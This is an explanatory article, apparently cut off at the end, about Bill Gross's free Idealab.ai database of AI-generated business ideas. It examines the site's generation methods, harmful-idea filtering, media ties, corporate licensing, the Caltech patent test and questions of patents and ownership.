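# Bill Gross's 1.2 million free AI-generated business ideas and the claim that new businesses can offset AI job losses

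## What Bill Gross released and why

Idealab.ai is a free public website with more than 1.2 million business ideas, all written by an AI system. The American entrepreneur Bill Gross opened it on 19 October 2026. Anyone can search the ideas and build a company on one without paying Gross. Brady (2026) announced the launch that morning in the business magazine Fortune. The article, *Bill Gross bets AI can help mass-produce 1 million new startups*, gives Gross's goal for the site as a million new businesses and 100 million new jobs.

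The ideas came from a language model, an AI system that is trained on text and writes text in response to instructions. Gross gave it 31 methods of his own for finding business ideas, along with about 17 million source documents, and kept its output.

The jobs figure connects the website to a wider worry that AI will take over work people are now paid to do. Gross wants the same technology to produce new employers quickly enough to make up for the lost jobs. In *Idealab's Bill Gross is giving away 1.2 million AI-generated business ideas*, Fortune's AI editor, Kahn (2026), wrote that a surge in new businesses could "partly offset" the damage to employment. That was more cautious than Fortune's headline about "making up for any job losses it causes". Kahn had already told Brady that it remained to be seen whether new businesses would offset the losses at all.

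### Gross and Idealab

Gross was born in 1958, earned an engineering degree at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) in 1981 and made his first fortune in software. Lotus Development bought one of his companies, and another, Knowledge Adventure, made educational programs. In 1996 he founded Idealab in Pasadena, California, as a startup incubator, an organisation that starts or hosts young companies and gives them money, staff and advice.

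Idealab generates its ideas internally, unlike many incubators, which take in founders who already have a plan. It states on its website that it does not accept outside business plans. Its staff look for large problems that technology might solve and test many ideas side by side. When one shows promise, they recruit a team and spin the project off as a company. With Idealab.ai, the ideas still come from Gross's side, but strangers have to supply the team and do the work.

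Idealab's best-known company is GoTo.com, a search engine that sold places in its results. Advertisers bought keywords and paid only when someone clicked their link. Battelle (2025), in *AI Is Breaking The Internet. Can Bill Gross Fix It?*, recalled that the audience booed and hissed when Gross presented it at the TED conference in February 1998, because he seemed to be putting a price on search results. GoTo.com could not match the traffic of the big web portals, so Gross supplied his paid listings to them. The company went public, changed its name to Overture and by 2002 had Microsoft, AOL and Yahoo as partners. Yahoo later bought it. Paid search later became the search industry's main business, which is why people in technology still listen when Gross proposes something that sounds odd.

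Gross announced his target of a million businesses in October 2026, but he had the idea at least twelve years earlier. In September 2014, he wanted to create a million startups through IdeaMarket, a project Fortune covered in *A one-stop shop for startup ideas* (Griffith, 2014).

Counts of the companies Idealab has created vary, and some of them cover different things:

- An undated page on Idealab's own website gives "145+ companies", with more than 45 stock-market listings and acquisitions.
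- A second undated page gives over 150, but Idealab counts there every company it has "incubated and participated in", which is a looser test.
- In August 2024 a press release, Idealab Studio's *ProRata Invents Generative AI Attribution Technology to Compensate and Credit Content Owners*, put the total at more than 150 for Idealab and Idealab Studio, a newer incubator that Gross also founded.
- In October 2026 Brady wrote of more than 175 and Kahn of "some 175".

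The 2024 press release also claimed over 50 successful stock-market listings. Idealab's own list shows about a dozen companies that went public. Most of the other entries are sales to other firms, so the figure of 50 probably includes acquisitions. Gross himself has described the figure of 175 companies as the number he helped create across 50 years as an entrepreneur, but Idealab has existed for only 30 of those years.

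### ProRata

Gross also runs ProRata, a company he founded in 2024 that pays publishers when AI answers draw on their work. He explained the method to Gelfand in *How Bill Gross is Ensuring Creators Get Their Fair Share*. A language model breaks an AI-written answer into claims, looks for those claims in the publishers' articles and works out how much each article contributed. ProRata keeps half of its subscription and advertising revenue and divides the other half among the publishers in those proportions. If an answer draws equally on Time and The Atlantic, and an advertiser pays $5 for a click on the ad beside it, ProRata keeps $2.50 and each magazine gets $1.25.

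ProRata opened its answer engine, Gist.ai, in December 2024. Digiday's *Boston Globe, Future, Vox Media join ProRata’s generative AI licensing model* later reported that, by the company's count, 500 publishers were licensing content to it. ProRata now sells search tools and advertising to publishers for their own sites, and says its library has over 700 publications. It has raised more than $75 million since its launch in 2024, according to MediaPost's *Publishers Tap 'Q&A Economy,' Deploy Ad-Supported Answer Engines*.

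ProRata and Idealab.ai are separate projects. ProRata is relevant here mainly because Fortune, which published most of the reporting on Idealab.ai, is one of the publishers that signed up with ProRata.

### Why he gave the ideas away

Gross told Kahn that he had always wanted Idealab to do good by starting many companies, "but I can't start 1.2 million", and that giving other people his methods and the results "could be a gift". He told Brady the project was "the biggest thing I could do" for the world, and compared the ten companies Idealab could work on at once with the 10,000 he thought possible now. Gross, who is 67 or 68, said in November that "I'll probably be doing this for the rest of my life", as quoted by Pringle (2026) in *U.S. labor force may resemble China's army of one-man companies*.

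He also thinks people talk too much about AI's dangers and too narrowly about its benefits. He complained to Kahn that optimists usually mention only curing cancer, when AI could address "so many other problems." In his view, a business is a way to solve a problem, so a database of business ideas is a list of problems with a proposed solution for each.

Idealab also stands to gain. Gross told Pringle that users need to contact his team only if they want funding or want to work with its tools, so the most committed users will tend to get in touch. Brady wrote that Idealab would be glad to get involved in some of the ventures, though she thought Gross mainly wanted to spread entrepreneurship. Large companies are supposed to cover the cost of the free site by paying for a private version of the system.

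### From the launch to late November

After the two Fortune pieces of 19 and 20 October, Gross took the project to Web Summit, a technology conference held in Lisbon from 9 to 12 November. He spoke on the main stage on the third day. The conference drew more than 70,000 participants, according to Correio Braziliense's *Em abertura de Web Summit 2026, Brasil é destacado pelos organizadores* (2026).

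In Lisbon he also described a different future from the one he had announced in October. He told Pringle that when he was pitching his million companies to investors, they mentioned that China has 30 million one-person companies. He now thought the United States could have 30 million too, "very small but all very profitable", and expected them to spread wealth more evenly and help with tax revenue.

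US statistics distinguish between these two kinds of firm. An employer business has at least one paid employee, while a one-person business, which official tables call a nonemployer business, has none. A million companies can provide 100 million jobs only if they average 100 jobs each. Thirty million one-person businesses would give 30 million people an income, or part of one, but would employ nobody else. Gross speaks of both as answers to AI job losses, but evidence that AI helps people work for themselves does not show that it will lead them to hire.

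On 16 November, Gross (2026) addressed large companies in *Don’t just use AI to cut costs. Use it to create growth*, an opinion article for Fortune. He argued that chief executives have plans for saving money with AI and almost none for earning it. He cited a survey by the consultancy EY-Parthenon in which 63% of growth leaders at large US companies said their organisations used AI primarily for efficiency and productivity, while 7% cited diversifying revenue. His claims were more modest than in his launch interviews, and he did not mention 100 million jobs. He wrote that AI makes ideas abundant and early experiments cheap, but that the hard part is still choosing the right opportunity, checking that customers want it and turning it into a viable business.

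The same day, at the Fortune 500 Innovation Forum in Detroit, Gross offered executives a $250,000-a-year licence to run his system on their own patents. Fortune covered the session in *What if the input isn’t the news?* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

Gross's last public appearance of this period was an interview on 25 November with Kim Komando, an American radio host who covers consumer technology. The episode, *1.2 Million Free AI Business Ideas* (2026), was aimed at listeners worried that AI would take their jobs, and was advertised as showing how anyone could turn existing skills into a "custom startup blueprint". Gross also described a $10 million business lesson he learned alongside Steven Spielberg, Adam Sandler and Chris Rock.

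### How many people have used it

Fortune published two figures for the site's audience on 17 November that are hard to reconcile. Lichtenberg reported that Gross said 131,000 people in 202 countries had searched the ideas since the launch (the 202 must include territories, since the United Nations has 193 members). Pringle reported more than 130,000 visitors in the past week, 28% of them from the United States.

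The site had been open for four weeks by then. Both numbers could be right if almost everyone came in the fourth week, or if most visitors looked around without searching. It seems more likely that somebody got the time period wrong, so the cautious reading is about 130,000 people in the first month.

Neither figure counts companies started, but the American share is relevant to the jobs goal. Pringle presented the plan as a boom in American entrepreneurship, whereas Brady wrote about entrepreneurship worldwide. If founders are distributed like visitors, more than 70% of them will be outside the United States, and most of the jobs they create will be too.

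### Fortune's part in the coverage

Fortune published most of the coverage of Idealab.ai in these weeks: Brady's launch item, Kahn's interview, Gross's own article and the two reports of 17 November. Other outlets added little independent coverage. The Brazilian site InfoMoney ran *Não use a IA apenas para cortar custos. Use-a para gerar crescimento* (2026), a Portuguese translation of Gross's Fortune opinion article, and Komando's episode was a friendly conversation with Gross.

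Fortune also has business ties to Gross. Idealab.ai was a partner of the Detroit forum and sponsored the session in which Gross made his offer. Fortune disclosed the partnership in a note above Gross's article and the sponsorship in Lichtenberg's report.

The ProRata agreement is older. Axios' *AI startup raises $25M, inks deals with major media companies* (2024) named Fortune among the first media companies to sign on for a share of ProRata's subscription revenue, along with the Financial Times, Axel Springer, The Atlantic and Universal Music Group. *FT, Atlantic, Axel Springer and Fortune get behind AI start-up’s per-use compensation* (Tobitt, 2024) quotes Fortune's chief executive, Anastasia Nyrkovskaya, praising ProRata's approach to attribution. Digiday still listed Fortune as a partner when ProRata reached 500 partner publishers. Gross also spoke for ProRata at a Fortune conference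 on AI in December 2024. The note above his November article identifies him as ProRata's chief executive but does not mention that Fortune had agreed to license its journalism to the company.

None of this shows that Fortune slanted its reporting. Kahn expressed doubt about the jobs claim from the first day, and Lichtenberg compared Gross's sales pitch with outside research that complicates it. The larger problem is that most of the figures about the project come from Gross, whichever outlet prints them. These include the number of ideas, the number of documents behind them, the roughly $1 million he spent on AI to produce the ideas, and the 131,000 users.

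## How the ideas were generated and what the website offers

The language model generated the ideas on Idealab.ai by applying Gross's 31 methods to about 17 million documents written by other people. This took about a month and cost roughly $1 million in AI charges, according to Lichtenberg.

### The source documents

Lichtenberg lists news coverage since 2000, patents, product recall notices, and complaints posted on Reddit and X. Kahn adds research reports, public company filings, and online forum threads. Much of this material is ordinary, such as the local news articles about potholes that Pringle mentions.

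The two lists differ on patents. Kahn wrote that the system used expired patents. Lichtenberg's "every patent since 1980" would include many that are still in force, since a US patent normally lasts 20 years from its filing date. Anyone may use the invention in an expired patent, but a founder who uses one that is still protected may need a licence.

"Every patent" probably means every American patent, because the worldwide total would exceed 17 million documents. The US patent office had issued about 4.2 million patents by the start of 1980 and passed 12 million in 2024. The roughly 7.8 million issued in between would make up nearly half of the 17 million documents.

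At a million dollars for 1.2 million ideas, each idea cost about 83 cents on average, and there were about 14 source documents per idea. One article may have produced several ideas, and many documents presumably produced none.

The budget works out at about 6 cents per document. Trying all 31 methods separately on every document would have left about a fifth of a cent for each of 527 million attempts. More likely, the model read each document once with the whole list of methods in its instructions, or a cheaper program first removed the documents that looked useless. The published accounts do not describe this part of the procedure.

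The 83 cents paid for text and did not cover staff time or the website. No one has reported that any of it was spent on asking customers whether they wanted the product.

### The 31 methods

Kahn describes the methods as creative prompts. Each one gives a person, or a model, a particular thing to look for.

In October Gross sorted them into three groups. Opportunities are problems to solve, such as friction, waste, danger or poor design. Enablers are things that make a solution more feasible than before, such as a scientific advance, a new material or a change in costs. Shifts are changes in regulation, behaviour, culture or geopolitics that make it a good moment to start a particular business.

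In his November Fortune article, Gross regrouped the same 31 methods into seven "lenses". Four start from demand (what people suffer, want or do) and three from supply (what has just become possible).

| Lens | Starts from | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Start from a pain | Demand | A problem of one's own or someone else's; friction, waiting, waste or danger |
| Make it radically better | Demand | Something that could become much faster, simpler, more convenient or automatic |
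| Open it to more people | Demand | An expensive service that new customers would buy if it cost less |
| Read the signals people leave | Demand | Repeated questions and complaints, workarounds, misuse, broken trust, ignored niches |
| Harness a new capability | Supply | A new technology for an old problem, or an existing ability sold in a new way |
| Get the timing right | Supply | Falling costs, a platform shift, a new regulation, or an old project that came too early |
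| Think big | Supply | A huge industry that has stopped changing, or a bold picture of a better future |

The article lists about two dozen things to look for, so it does not cover all 31. The categories are also loose. In October, falling costs were an enabler and regulatory change was a shift, but in November both came under timing. "Think big" is an odd fit for the supply side, since a bold vision does not depend on anything newly possible.

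The split between demand and supply is still useful, because the two kinds of idea tend to fail in different ways. An idea that starts from a complaint addresses a real problem, but there may be no affordable way to fix it, or the people complaining may not pay. An idea that starts from a new technology can probably be built, but may have no customers.

Some of the methods are much older than the AI system. The falling-cost method resembles a lesson that Gross called "Use Moore's Law" in *Celebrating 25 years of Building Companies that Improve the World*. Moore's Law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Gross said that computing power had fallen in price further and faster than anything else, and that founders should look for businesses that benefit from the decline.

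In his November article, Gross gives the example of an established logistics firm that can predict delivery disruptions and might sell a planning service to smaller shippers. He added that customers would still have to show that the problem was worth paying to solve.

### An illustration: one news story, two lenses

The following story and both ideas are invented, to show how the choice of lens changes the result.

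Suppose a local newspaper reports that a city of 200,000 people gets 9,000 pothole complaints a year. Road crews take five weeks to fill a hole, and the city pays drivers $400,000 a year for damage to their cars.

With "Start from a pain", the model might pick out the five-week wait and propose a repair contractor that fills any reported hole within 48 hours for a fixed price. The city would be the customer, and the founder would need a truck, materials, insurance and some road work experience.

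With "Get the timing right", the model would identify technology that has become cheap enough to change the problem, such as cameras and image-recognition software. It could propose putting cameras on garbage trucks, which already drive down every street each week, and selling the city a map of cracks before they turn into holes. The customer is the same, but this founder needs to know software and can sell the product to other cities without buying more trucks.

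So one document can produce ideas for two quite different companies, suited to different people. It can also produce an idea that is already in use, since several firms sell cities camera surveys of road surfaces. If 500 newspapers ran similar pothole stories, the model could propose the 48-hour contractor 500 times.

### The models Gross credits

Gross says the project would have failed six months earlier, around April 2026. He told Brady that it depended on the quality of "Fable and GPT-6", models made by Anthropic and OpenAI, and that before then "gibberish would come out". He did not say how the work was divided between the two models.

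"Gibberish" is probably too strong a word, since language models could write fluent business ideas well before April 2026. Their more familiar fault was that the ideas were too similar. Pioneer Square Labs (PSL), a Seattle firm that creates startups much as Idealab does, had this problem when it built a similar system. PSL's *How We Used AI to Generate 10,000 Vetted Startup Ideas* reports that when the staff simply asked for good ideas, they got variations on one concept, whether they asked for five or fifty.

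PSL fixed this by changing the instructions. It combined more than 150 industries, 200 job titles and 50 workflows through ten templates, and blocked clichés such as URL shorteners. Using Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus models, it then got results that it says matched or beat its staff's analysis. Gross's 31 methods similarly push the model away from its first answer. Newer models may well have helped too, but he has not published a comparison of old and new output, so it is hard to say how much.

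Brady tried the site, and its suggestions included an "expert-owned interpretive news desk". The title is intelligible, but it doesn't on its own make clear what the business would sell or who would pay for it.

### What a visitor can do

A database of 1.2 million entries is useless without a way to narrow it down. Brady and Kahn describe several:

- Visitors can search by industry, skill, personal interest or place.
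- They can upload a résumé or LinkedIn profile and get ideas that suit their background.
- They can look for ideas that fit a budget. For a business that costs $50,000 to start, the site shows about 32,000 options, which is under 3% of the total.
- People who already have an idea can upload a business plan and ask the system to refine it, or to generate 100 neighbouring ideas.
- Companies and universities can search for ideas connected to their own patents.

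The budget filter's $50,000 label is better treated as a rough guide than as a quote. Start-up costs are forecasts, so they are harder for a founder to check than a skill or a location, and they vary a great deal from place to place. Brady wrote that Gross was still creating ways to quantify likely costs.

Uploading a plan also carries a risk, because it gives a founder's unpublished idea to people whose business is starting companies. Founders who want to keep an idea secret should read the site's terms on storage and reuse before uploading.

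The published ideas are not exclusive. Gross told Pringle that he wants several people to take the same one, because each will change it and they will probably be in different markets, such as Egypt and Venezuela. He hopes these founders will eventually collaborate. This works well for the pothole contractor, since a firm in Cairo takes no business from one in Caracas, but less well for software, which sells across borders. The matching tool could also increase the overlap if it gives people with similar résumés in the same city the same top results.

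Other parts of the site were still plans at launch. The main one is a "periodic table of business functions", which would set out the functions a company needs to operate and guide founders through them step by step. Gross also wants a community where founders can find help, and later versions that introduce them to funders and partners. Martin Whittaker of JUST Capital, a nonprofit that ranks companies on their conduct, has asked him for a filter for disadvantaged cities, for use by investors who want to support startups there.

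### Cloudflare's credits

The most concrete help comes from Cloudflare, a company that protects and speeds up websites and rents out computing and storage. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, committed $100,000 in credits to each startup using the platform. He told Brady that matching entrepreneurs with "vetted business ideas" seemed a "killer way" to encourage more entrepreneurship.

The credits pay only for Cloudflare's own services, so a founder cannot spend them on wages, rent or a truck. If Gross reached his million companies, the pledge would total $100 billion at list prices, many times Cloudflare's annual revenue. Prince can make the offer because most startups would use only a small part of their credits, and because some would become paying customers when the credits ran out.

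Cloudflare already had a startup programme, and its ordinary terms are much narrower than "each startup" suggests. According to its programme page, Cloudflare offers $10,000 in credits to self-funded founders and reserves the $100,000 level for startups funded by an investor affiliated with the programme. Credits last one year. Applicants must be developing a technology product and have a working website, and consultancies and service agencies are excluded. Storage on Cloudflare's main service is capped at $10,000, and new startups cannot use the credits for Workers AI, its service for running AI models.

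Brady does not say whether Idealab.ai users get these terms or special ones. Unless Cloudflare waives at least the investor rule, only the few startups that find an affiliated backer would get the $100,000 in credits. In the pothole example, the camera company could use the credits to process and store its images, but the repair contractor would hardly need them and would probably not qualify under the ordinary rules.

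### The 100,000 ideas that Gross removed

Gross removed about 100,000 ideas that, in Brady's words, "could be deployed to do harm". If 1.2 million remained after that, he removed roughly one idea in 13. Brady doesn't give the criteria for "harm", which could cover anything from weapons to fraud to lending that traps poor borrowers.

Software almost certainly did most of the sorting, because a person who spent one minute on each of 1.3 million ideas would need more than ten years of full-time work. Any automatic filter lets some dangerous ideas through and throws out some harmless ones. Readers can't tell from the total of 100,000 how many mistakes of each kind there were, as two made-up cases show.

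| Assumption or result | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas generated | 1,300,000 | 1,300,000 |
| Truly dangerous | 13,000 | 100,000 |
| Share of dangerous ideas the filter catches | 95% | 95% |
| Share of harmless ideas it removes by mistake | 7% | 0.5% |
| Total removed | about 102,000 | 101,000 |
| Harmless ideas lost | about 90,000 | 6,000 |
| Dangerous ideas still online | 650 | 5,000 |

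Both cases end with about 100,000 removals. In case A, almost nine in ten of the removed ideas were harmless. In case B, the filter removed far fewer harmless ideas but left 5,000 dangerous ones on the site. To tell which case is closer to the truth, someone would have to check random samples of both the removed and the published ideas by hand.

Gross's methods make it harder than usual to separate dangerous ideas from safe ones. One method is to remove danger, and the sources include product recalls, so the model must have written many ideas for protecting people from poisons, fires and faulty medical devices. A crude filter would remove a kit for detecting poison because its description resembles that of a kit for making poison. A dangerous idea can also look harmless. For example, a stalker could use a service that helps relatives find each other from phone location data.

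Filtering the stored ideas also does not screen new ones. The site can generate 100 ideas similar to any plan a visitor uploads, and unless it filters those too, a visitor could recover an idea Gross had removed.

### Duplicates, scores and competitors

Prince called the ideas "vetted", but published accounts of Idealab.ai describe only one check, the removal of harmful ideas. Gross may also have removed duplicates, scored the ideas, and compared them with existing companies, but the accounts don't cover this. Without that information, outsiders can't tell how many different businesses the 1.2 million entries represent.

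PSL was more open about its much smaller project. Its system generated 160,000 ideas and removed near-duplicates. Sonnet then reworked each idea against criteria such as how badly customers need the product and whether each sale would make money. PSL kept the top 10,000, or one in 16, and Opus, a stronger and more expensive model, examined their weaknesses and scored them again. PSL spent $5,000, or 50 cents for each idea it kept. If Gross had kept the same share, he would have needed more than 19 million raw ideas to get 1.2 million.

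PSL's method has weak points too. Models from one company both wrote and graded the ideas. To find duplicates, PSL relied partly on Levenshtein distance, the number of single-letter changes needed to turn one text into another. PSL said its checks would match "AI that drafts sales emails" with an AI that writes "outbound prospecting messages". Those phrases mean nearly the same thing but are spelled very differently, so a program would have to compare meanings, not letters, to match them. The 1.2 million ideas also form about 720 billion possible pairs, so the program needs a quick way to skip most of them.

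In Stanford eCorner's *Can You Objectively Compare Ideas?* (2011), Gross said that comparing ideas at Idealab, where people did the scoring, was "very hard" and "very emotional". His team included impact as one of the measures and sometimes chose the idea that would do more good over the one with better business prospects. An automatic score would need a fixed rule for that trade-off, and founders who need an income within six months would probably want a different rule from his.

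### Paying the authors of the sources

Gross's other company, ProRata, pays publishers when AI answers use their work. A Caltech alumni profile describes it as his attempt to make lawsuits over unpaid use of copyrighted material unnecessary. Idealab.ai used more than two decades of news stories, along with posts from Reddit and X. The published accounts do not mention payments to the people who wrote this material or licences from the publishers.

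There are reasons to treat the two projects differently. Patents and company filings are public records that anyone may read for ideas. Copyright protects an article's wording, not its facts or ideas, so a reporter who writes about potholes has no claim on a pothole-repair business. The free site also has no revenue from visitors to share.

But Gross defended ProRata on grounds of fairness as well as law, and much of his argument applies here. The reporter did the work of finding the problem, and the system could not have proposed the business without some such source. Gross also plans to earn money from the system by licensing it to large companies. He is unusually well placed to work out who contributed what, since ProRata's software already traces AI-written text back to the articles behind it. ProRata's agreements with publishers would not automatically cover Idealab.ai, so he would have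 to negotiate new ones.

Crediting writers would cost less than paying them. If an entry links to the articles behind it, the writers may gain some readers, and a founder can check that the problem is real before spending $50,000 on it.

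## Patents, ownership and the companies asked to pay

The $250,000-a-year licence that Gross offered executives in Detroit is meant to pay for the free site. A buyer could use the system on its trade secrets and abandoned research as well as its patents. Lichtenberg reported that five companies can try it for a year at $25,000 each.

Four full licences would bring in $1 million a year, about what Gross spent on AI to write the free ideas. The five pilots would bring in only $125,000, so their main use is probably to produce satisfied customers he can cite. Gross said companies with "100 billion dollar year R and D budgets" would pay so that entrepreneurs don't have to. Hardly any company spends that much on research, but a full licence would take only 0.25% of even a $100 million budget.

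These companies may not need Gross. Building his free database cost about 6 cents per source document. At that rate, processing the roughly 21,000 patents that Brady found under 3M's name would cost about $1,250. The corporate version may analyze each patent more thoroughly, but Gross has outlined his methods in Fortune, and any company can rent a strong language model. A customer would mostly be paying for Idealab's experience in telling good ideas from bad ones.

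According to Lichtenberg, Idealab tried the system on public patents from 113 of the companies at the forum and gave each one a printed sheet of ideas "that you're not already doing." Gross called the sheets a teaser. He is more interested in the material that companies keep private, which is harder to ask for. US law protects a trade secret only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, so a customer would need a strict confidentiality agreement. The customer would also be giving its shelved research to a firm that hopes to sell the same service to its competitors.

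### The Caltech test

Gross tried the corporate version on patents from Caltech. He said that he asked its technology-transfer office, which licenses the university's inventions to companies, for four patents, and that the staff offered him all 9,000. The system processed 9,978 and generated 3,867 business ideas that Gross said Caltech "should either build or license."

That is 39 proposals for every 100 patents. The 39% is not a success rate, since one patent can inspire several businesses and one business can draw on several patents. For comparison, these are the office's own results, from Caltech's *FY2024 Impact Report* and *FY2025 Impact Report* (2026).

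| | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| New inventions reported by campus researchers | 112 | 132 |
| US patents issued | 151 | 135 |
| Active US patents | 2,040 | 2,058 |
| Licences granted, including options | 59 | 58 |
| Startups | 8 | 8 |

At 59 deals a year, Caltech would need about 65 years to license 3,867 businesses. Gross could fairly say that this shows how much the office leaves undone, although a proposal is very different from a deal. The system can write a proposal for less than a dollar, judging by the cost of the free ideas, and nobody has to risk anything on it. A licence requires a company that will pay for the invention, and a startup requires people willing to spend years on it.

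One of Caltech's own successes shows how much work can follow a valuable idea. In 1998 the Caltech biologist Raymond Deshaies had a poster next to one by Craig Crews of Yale at a scientific meeting. Together they came up with a new kind of drug molecule, one that marks a disease-causing protein so that the cell destroys it. They published their first joint paper about three years later. The first drug designed this way went to US regulators for approval in September 2025, after 27 years and a great deal of laboratory work. More than 100 biotech companies now have programmes in the field.

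Caltech had 2,058 active US patents in fiscal 2025, so nearly 8,000 of the 9,978 in the patent count must be something else, such as expired patents, foreign patents or applications. Caltech cannot license an expired patent. If Gross's system drew its proposals evenly from all 9,978, only about 800 proposals would be based on an active US patent.

Larry Gilbert, who set up the office in 1995, filed a provisional patent application on every invention that researchers reported to him. Caltech therefore built up patents on many inventions that no one had first judged commercially promising. That would explain why companies passed over most of them, though companies may also have missed a few good ones.

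Caltech was a friendly place to run the test, since Gross is an alumnus and a trustee and funds the Bill Gross Prize for Entrepreneurship, a student competition that the same technology-transfer office helps to run. Lichtenberg reports Gross's count of the proposals but no assessment of them by Caltech. The test also seems to have used public material, because Brady's search for Caltech on the free site in October had already turned up exactly 9,978 patents. A corporate customer can therefore learn little from the test about how the system would handle secret research, which is what the licence is for.

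Caltech's licensing staff could run a better test at little cost by grading 100 of the proposals, picked at random and mixed with 100 written by people, without knowing which were which.

### Why companies leave patents unused

Gross's pitch depends on companies having valuable research that they aren't using. He wrote in his November article that some companies have patents, trade secrets or research they shelved because building on them would have taken too many staff, and that "Startups would kill for these." If AI has made early experiments much cheaper, a project that a company sensibly rejected in 2015 may be worth reconsidering.

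But big companies also have good reasons to leave a patent unused. In *Patents to Products* (Argente, Baslandze and colleagues, 2025), Sara Moreira, an economist at Northwestern University's Kellogg School of Management, and three co-authors linked patents to the consumer goods that firms sold. The data came from barcode scanners in American shops between 2006 and 2015 and covered about 1.4 million products, according to Kellogg Insight's *How Big Companies Use Patents to Play Defense* (2026).

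The economists matched patents and products by company name, then sorted the products into categories, such as batteries or yogurt. They put each patent in the category whose descriptions were most similar to the patent's text. For example, they matched a patent on water-soluble film to Tide Pods laundry detergent. This let them follow one firm in one category from year to year and check whether new patents led to new products.

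In a March 2023 draft, Argente and colleagues found that when a firm's patent filings rose by 10%, its product launches rose by an average of only 0.4% the following year. The link was even weaker for large firms, which filed more patents but launched fewer products for their size. The smallest fifth of firms introduced one new product a year for every five they already sold, while the largest fifth introduced one for every seven. Firms that had never filed a patent introduced more than half of all new products.

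Market leaders made money from their patents anyway. Their revenue rose after they filed, by more than their new products could explain, and their competitors launched fewer products in the same category. Small firms gained no extra revenue beyond sales of their new products. The economists found that neither slower launches by the leaders nor licensing to other firms explained the pattern.

Their explanation is that a market leader's new product takes sales from its old ones. Suppose a company sells $500 million of razors a year and patents a blade that lasts five times as long. A small competitor with that patent would launch the blade at once. The leader might earn more by keeping the patent and not launching the blade, because the patent stops everyone else from selling it. Moreira calls this kind of patent a "defensive tool".

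In the 2023 draft, the economists estimated that 61.6% of an average firm's patent filings, and 83.5% of those by the largest firms, were strategic, meaning that they deterred competitors without leading to a product. The economists called these model-based figures back-of-the-envelope calculations, so the exact percentages don't deserve much weight, and the study covers only consumer goods. Still, the finding is a serious problem for Gross, because he wants the largest firms as customers. A sheet of businesses they are "not already doing" will include some they have decided not to do. Licensing those patents to a startup would be even worse for them, since it would let in the competitor they were trying to keep out.

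Good evidence also supports Gross's side. In *The Value of Corporate Patent Utilization*, Harford, He and Qiu (2026) compared the text of companies' patents with their product announcements from 2002 to 2022. They counted a patent as used if its text was unusually close to the announcement of a new product from the same company. They then calculated what share of its recent patents each company was using.

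Companies that used more of their patents did better afterwards. An increase in use of one standard deviation was associated with 30% more new products the next year and sales growth 0.86 to 1.29 percentage points higher over the next three years. Successful companies might have more money to develop their patents, so the researchers looked at changes in patent use caused by trends across a whole field of technology, outside the company and its direct rivals. The benefits remained.

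Harford and colleagues use Kodak to warn that the defensive choice can be disastrous in the long run. Two of its engineers filed a patent on a digital camera in 1977, but managers held the product back because they feared it would hurt film sales. Kodak filed for bankruptcy in 2012. Its managers already knew about the camera, though, so another sheet of ideas would not have helped them unless it also changed their minds about film.

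Most of the gains in this study came from high-value patents, and the gains were larger in competitive markets. Gross would therefore help a customer more by finding its five best unused patents than by writing thousands of proposals. His most promising customers may be mid-sized firms under pressure from competitors, rather than the very large companies he had in mind in Detroit.

### Idealab as an investor

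Idealab could also earn money by investing in companies that start from the free ideas. Founders have to ask for the investment, and the launch coverage does not say how much money is available or what share of a company Idealab would want.

Fortune reported in 2014 that Gross's earlier project, IdeaMarket, had $2.5 million to invest from Idealab, the AOL co-founder Steve Case and two venture capital firms. Gross had by then received 47 submissions from would-be founders and picked four, three of which went on to raise outside money. That is a good record, but he chose fewer than one in ten submissions, and $2.5 million divided among a million companies would give each one $2.50.

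Investors in young companies usually make most of their money from a few that grow very large. So Idealab would have more reason to back the pothole-camera company, which could sell its software to hundreds of cities, than the repair crew with one truck. Most of the million companies Gross hopes for would have to find funding elsewhere.

### Who can own a free idea

No one can own a business idea just by writing it down, because copyright covers only the wording. If the site suggests a 48-hour pothole service, any number of founders can start one without permission.

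Even the wording of the entries may be free to copy. Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, asked courts to recognise his AI system, DABUS, as a creator. He lost, and the US Supreme Court declined to hear either his patent case or his copyright case, according to R&D World's *When AI does the inventing, the patent system doesn't want to know*. Under those rulings, text an AI system wrote without a human author gets no US copyright. Gross may have rights in the parts people made, such as the site's design and the text of his 31 methods.

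Press coverage does not quote the site's terms of use. The closest thing to a public licence is Gross's remark to Pringle that "people can just take the ideas and go with them." The remark makes his intention clear, but founders cannot rely on an interview as they could on a contract. They would need to check the written terms to see whether Idealab claims any share of the resulting companies and who is responsible if an idea infringes a patent.

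A founder can own most of what comes after the idea, including the brand name, the software and the customer contracts, which is enough for many small businesses. A company that needs to stop competitors from using an invention will want a patent, which is harder to get if the invention started from an AI-written idea.

### Can a founder patent one?

US patent law recognizes only humans as inventors. The federal appeals court that handles patent cases ruled this in 2022 in *Thaler v. Vidal*, after Stephen Thaler had named his AI system, DABUS, as the sole inventor of a food container and a flashing emergency light.

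A person who uses AI can still be an inventor. The US Patent and Trademark Office's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) compares AI to laboratory equipment and applies the same test as for any other invention. The person must have conceived the invention, which means having a definite solution in mind. Someone who has only a broad aim or a plan for further research does not qualify.

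Vague entries leave founders more room to invent something they can patent than detailed ones do. Suppose the site proposes using cameras on garbage trucks to find cracks, and a founder then works out a new way to tell a crack from a shadow by comparing pictures taken a week apart. The founder conceived that method and can apply for a patent on it. If the entry had already described the whole method, the founder would only have copied it, and there would be no human inventor to name.

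The Patent Office normally presumes that the people named on an application are the real inventors, so it might well grant the patent in the second case too. The patent would be at risk later if a competitor challenged it in court and found the entry on Idealab.ai. For this reason, Morgan Lewis' *USPTO Issues Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) recommends documenting what the humans contributed. Companies are already careful about whom they name as inventors. Ball's *Changing Strategies To Protect Your Autonomous AI's IP* (2026) notes that the biotech company Insilico Medicine credited its AI platform with discovering a drug candidate but listed only people on the patent.

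The rules differ somewhat abroad, where most of the site's visitors live. Germany's Federal Patent Court accepted an application that named Thaler as the inventor "who prompted" DABUS, and South Africa granted Thaler a patent without a substantive examination of the invention.

### When a published idea blocks a patent

An invention must also be new to be patented. Examiners compare each application with the prior art, which is everything already public that can block a patent on the same invention. A web page can count as prior art if interested people could find it before the applicant filed.

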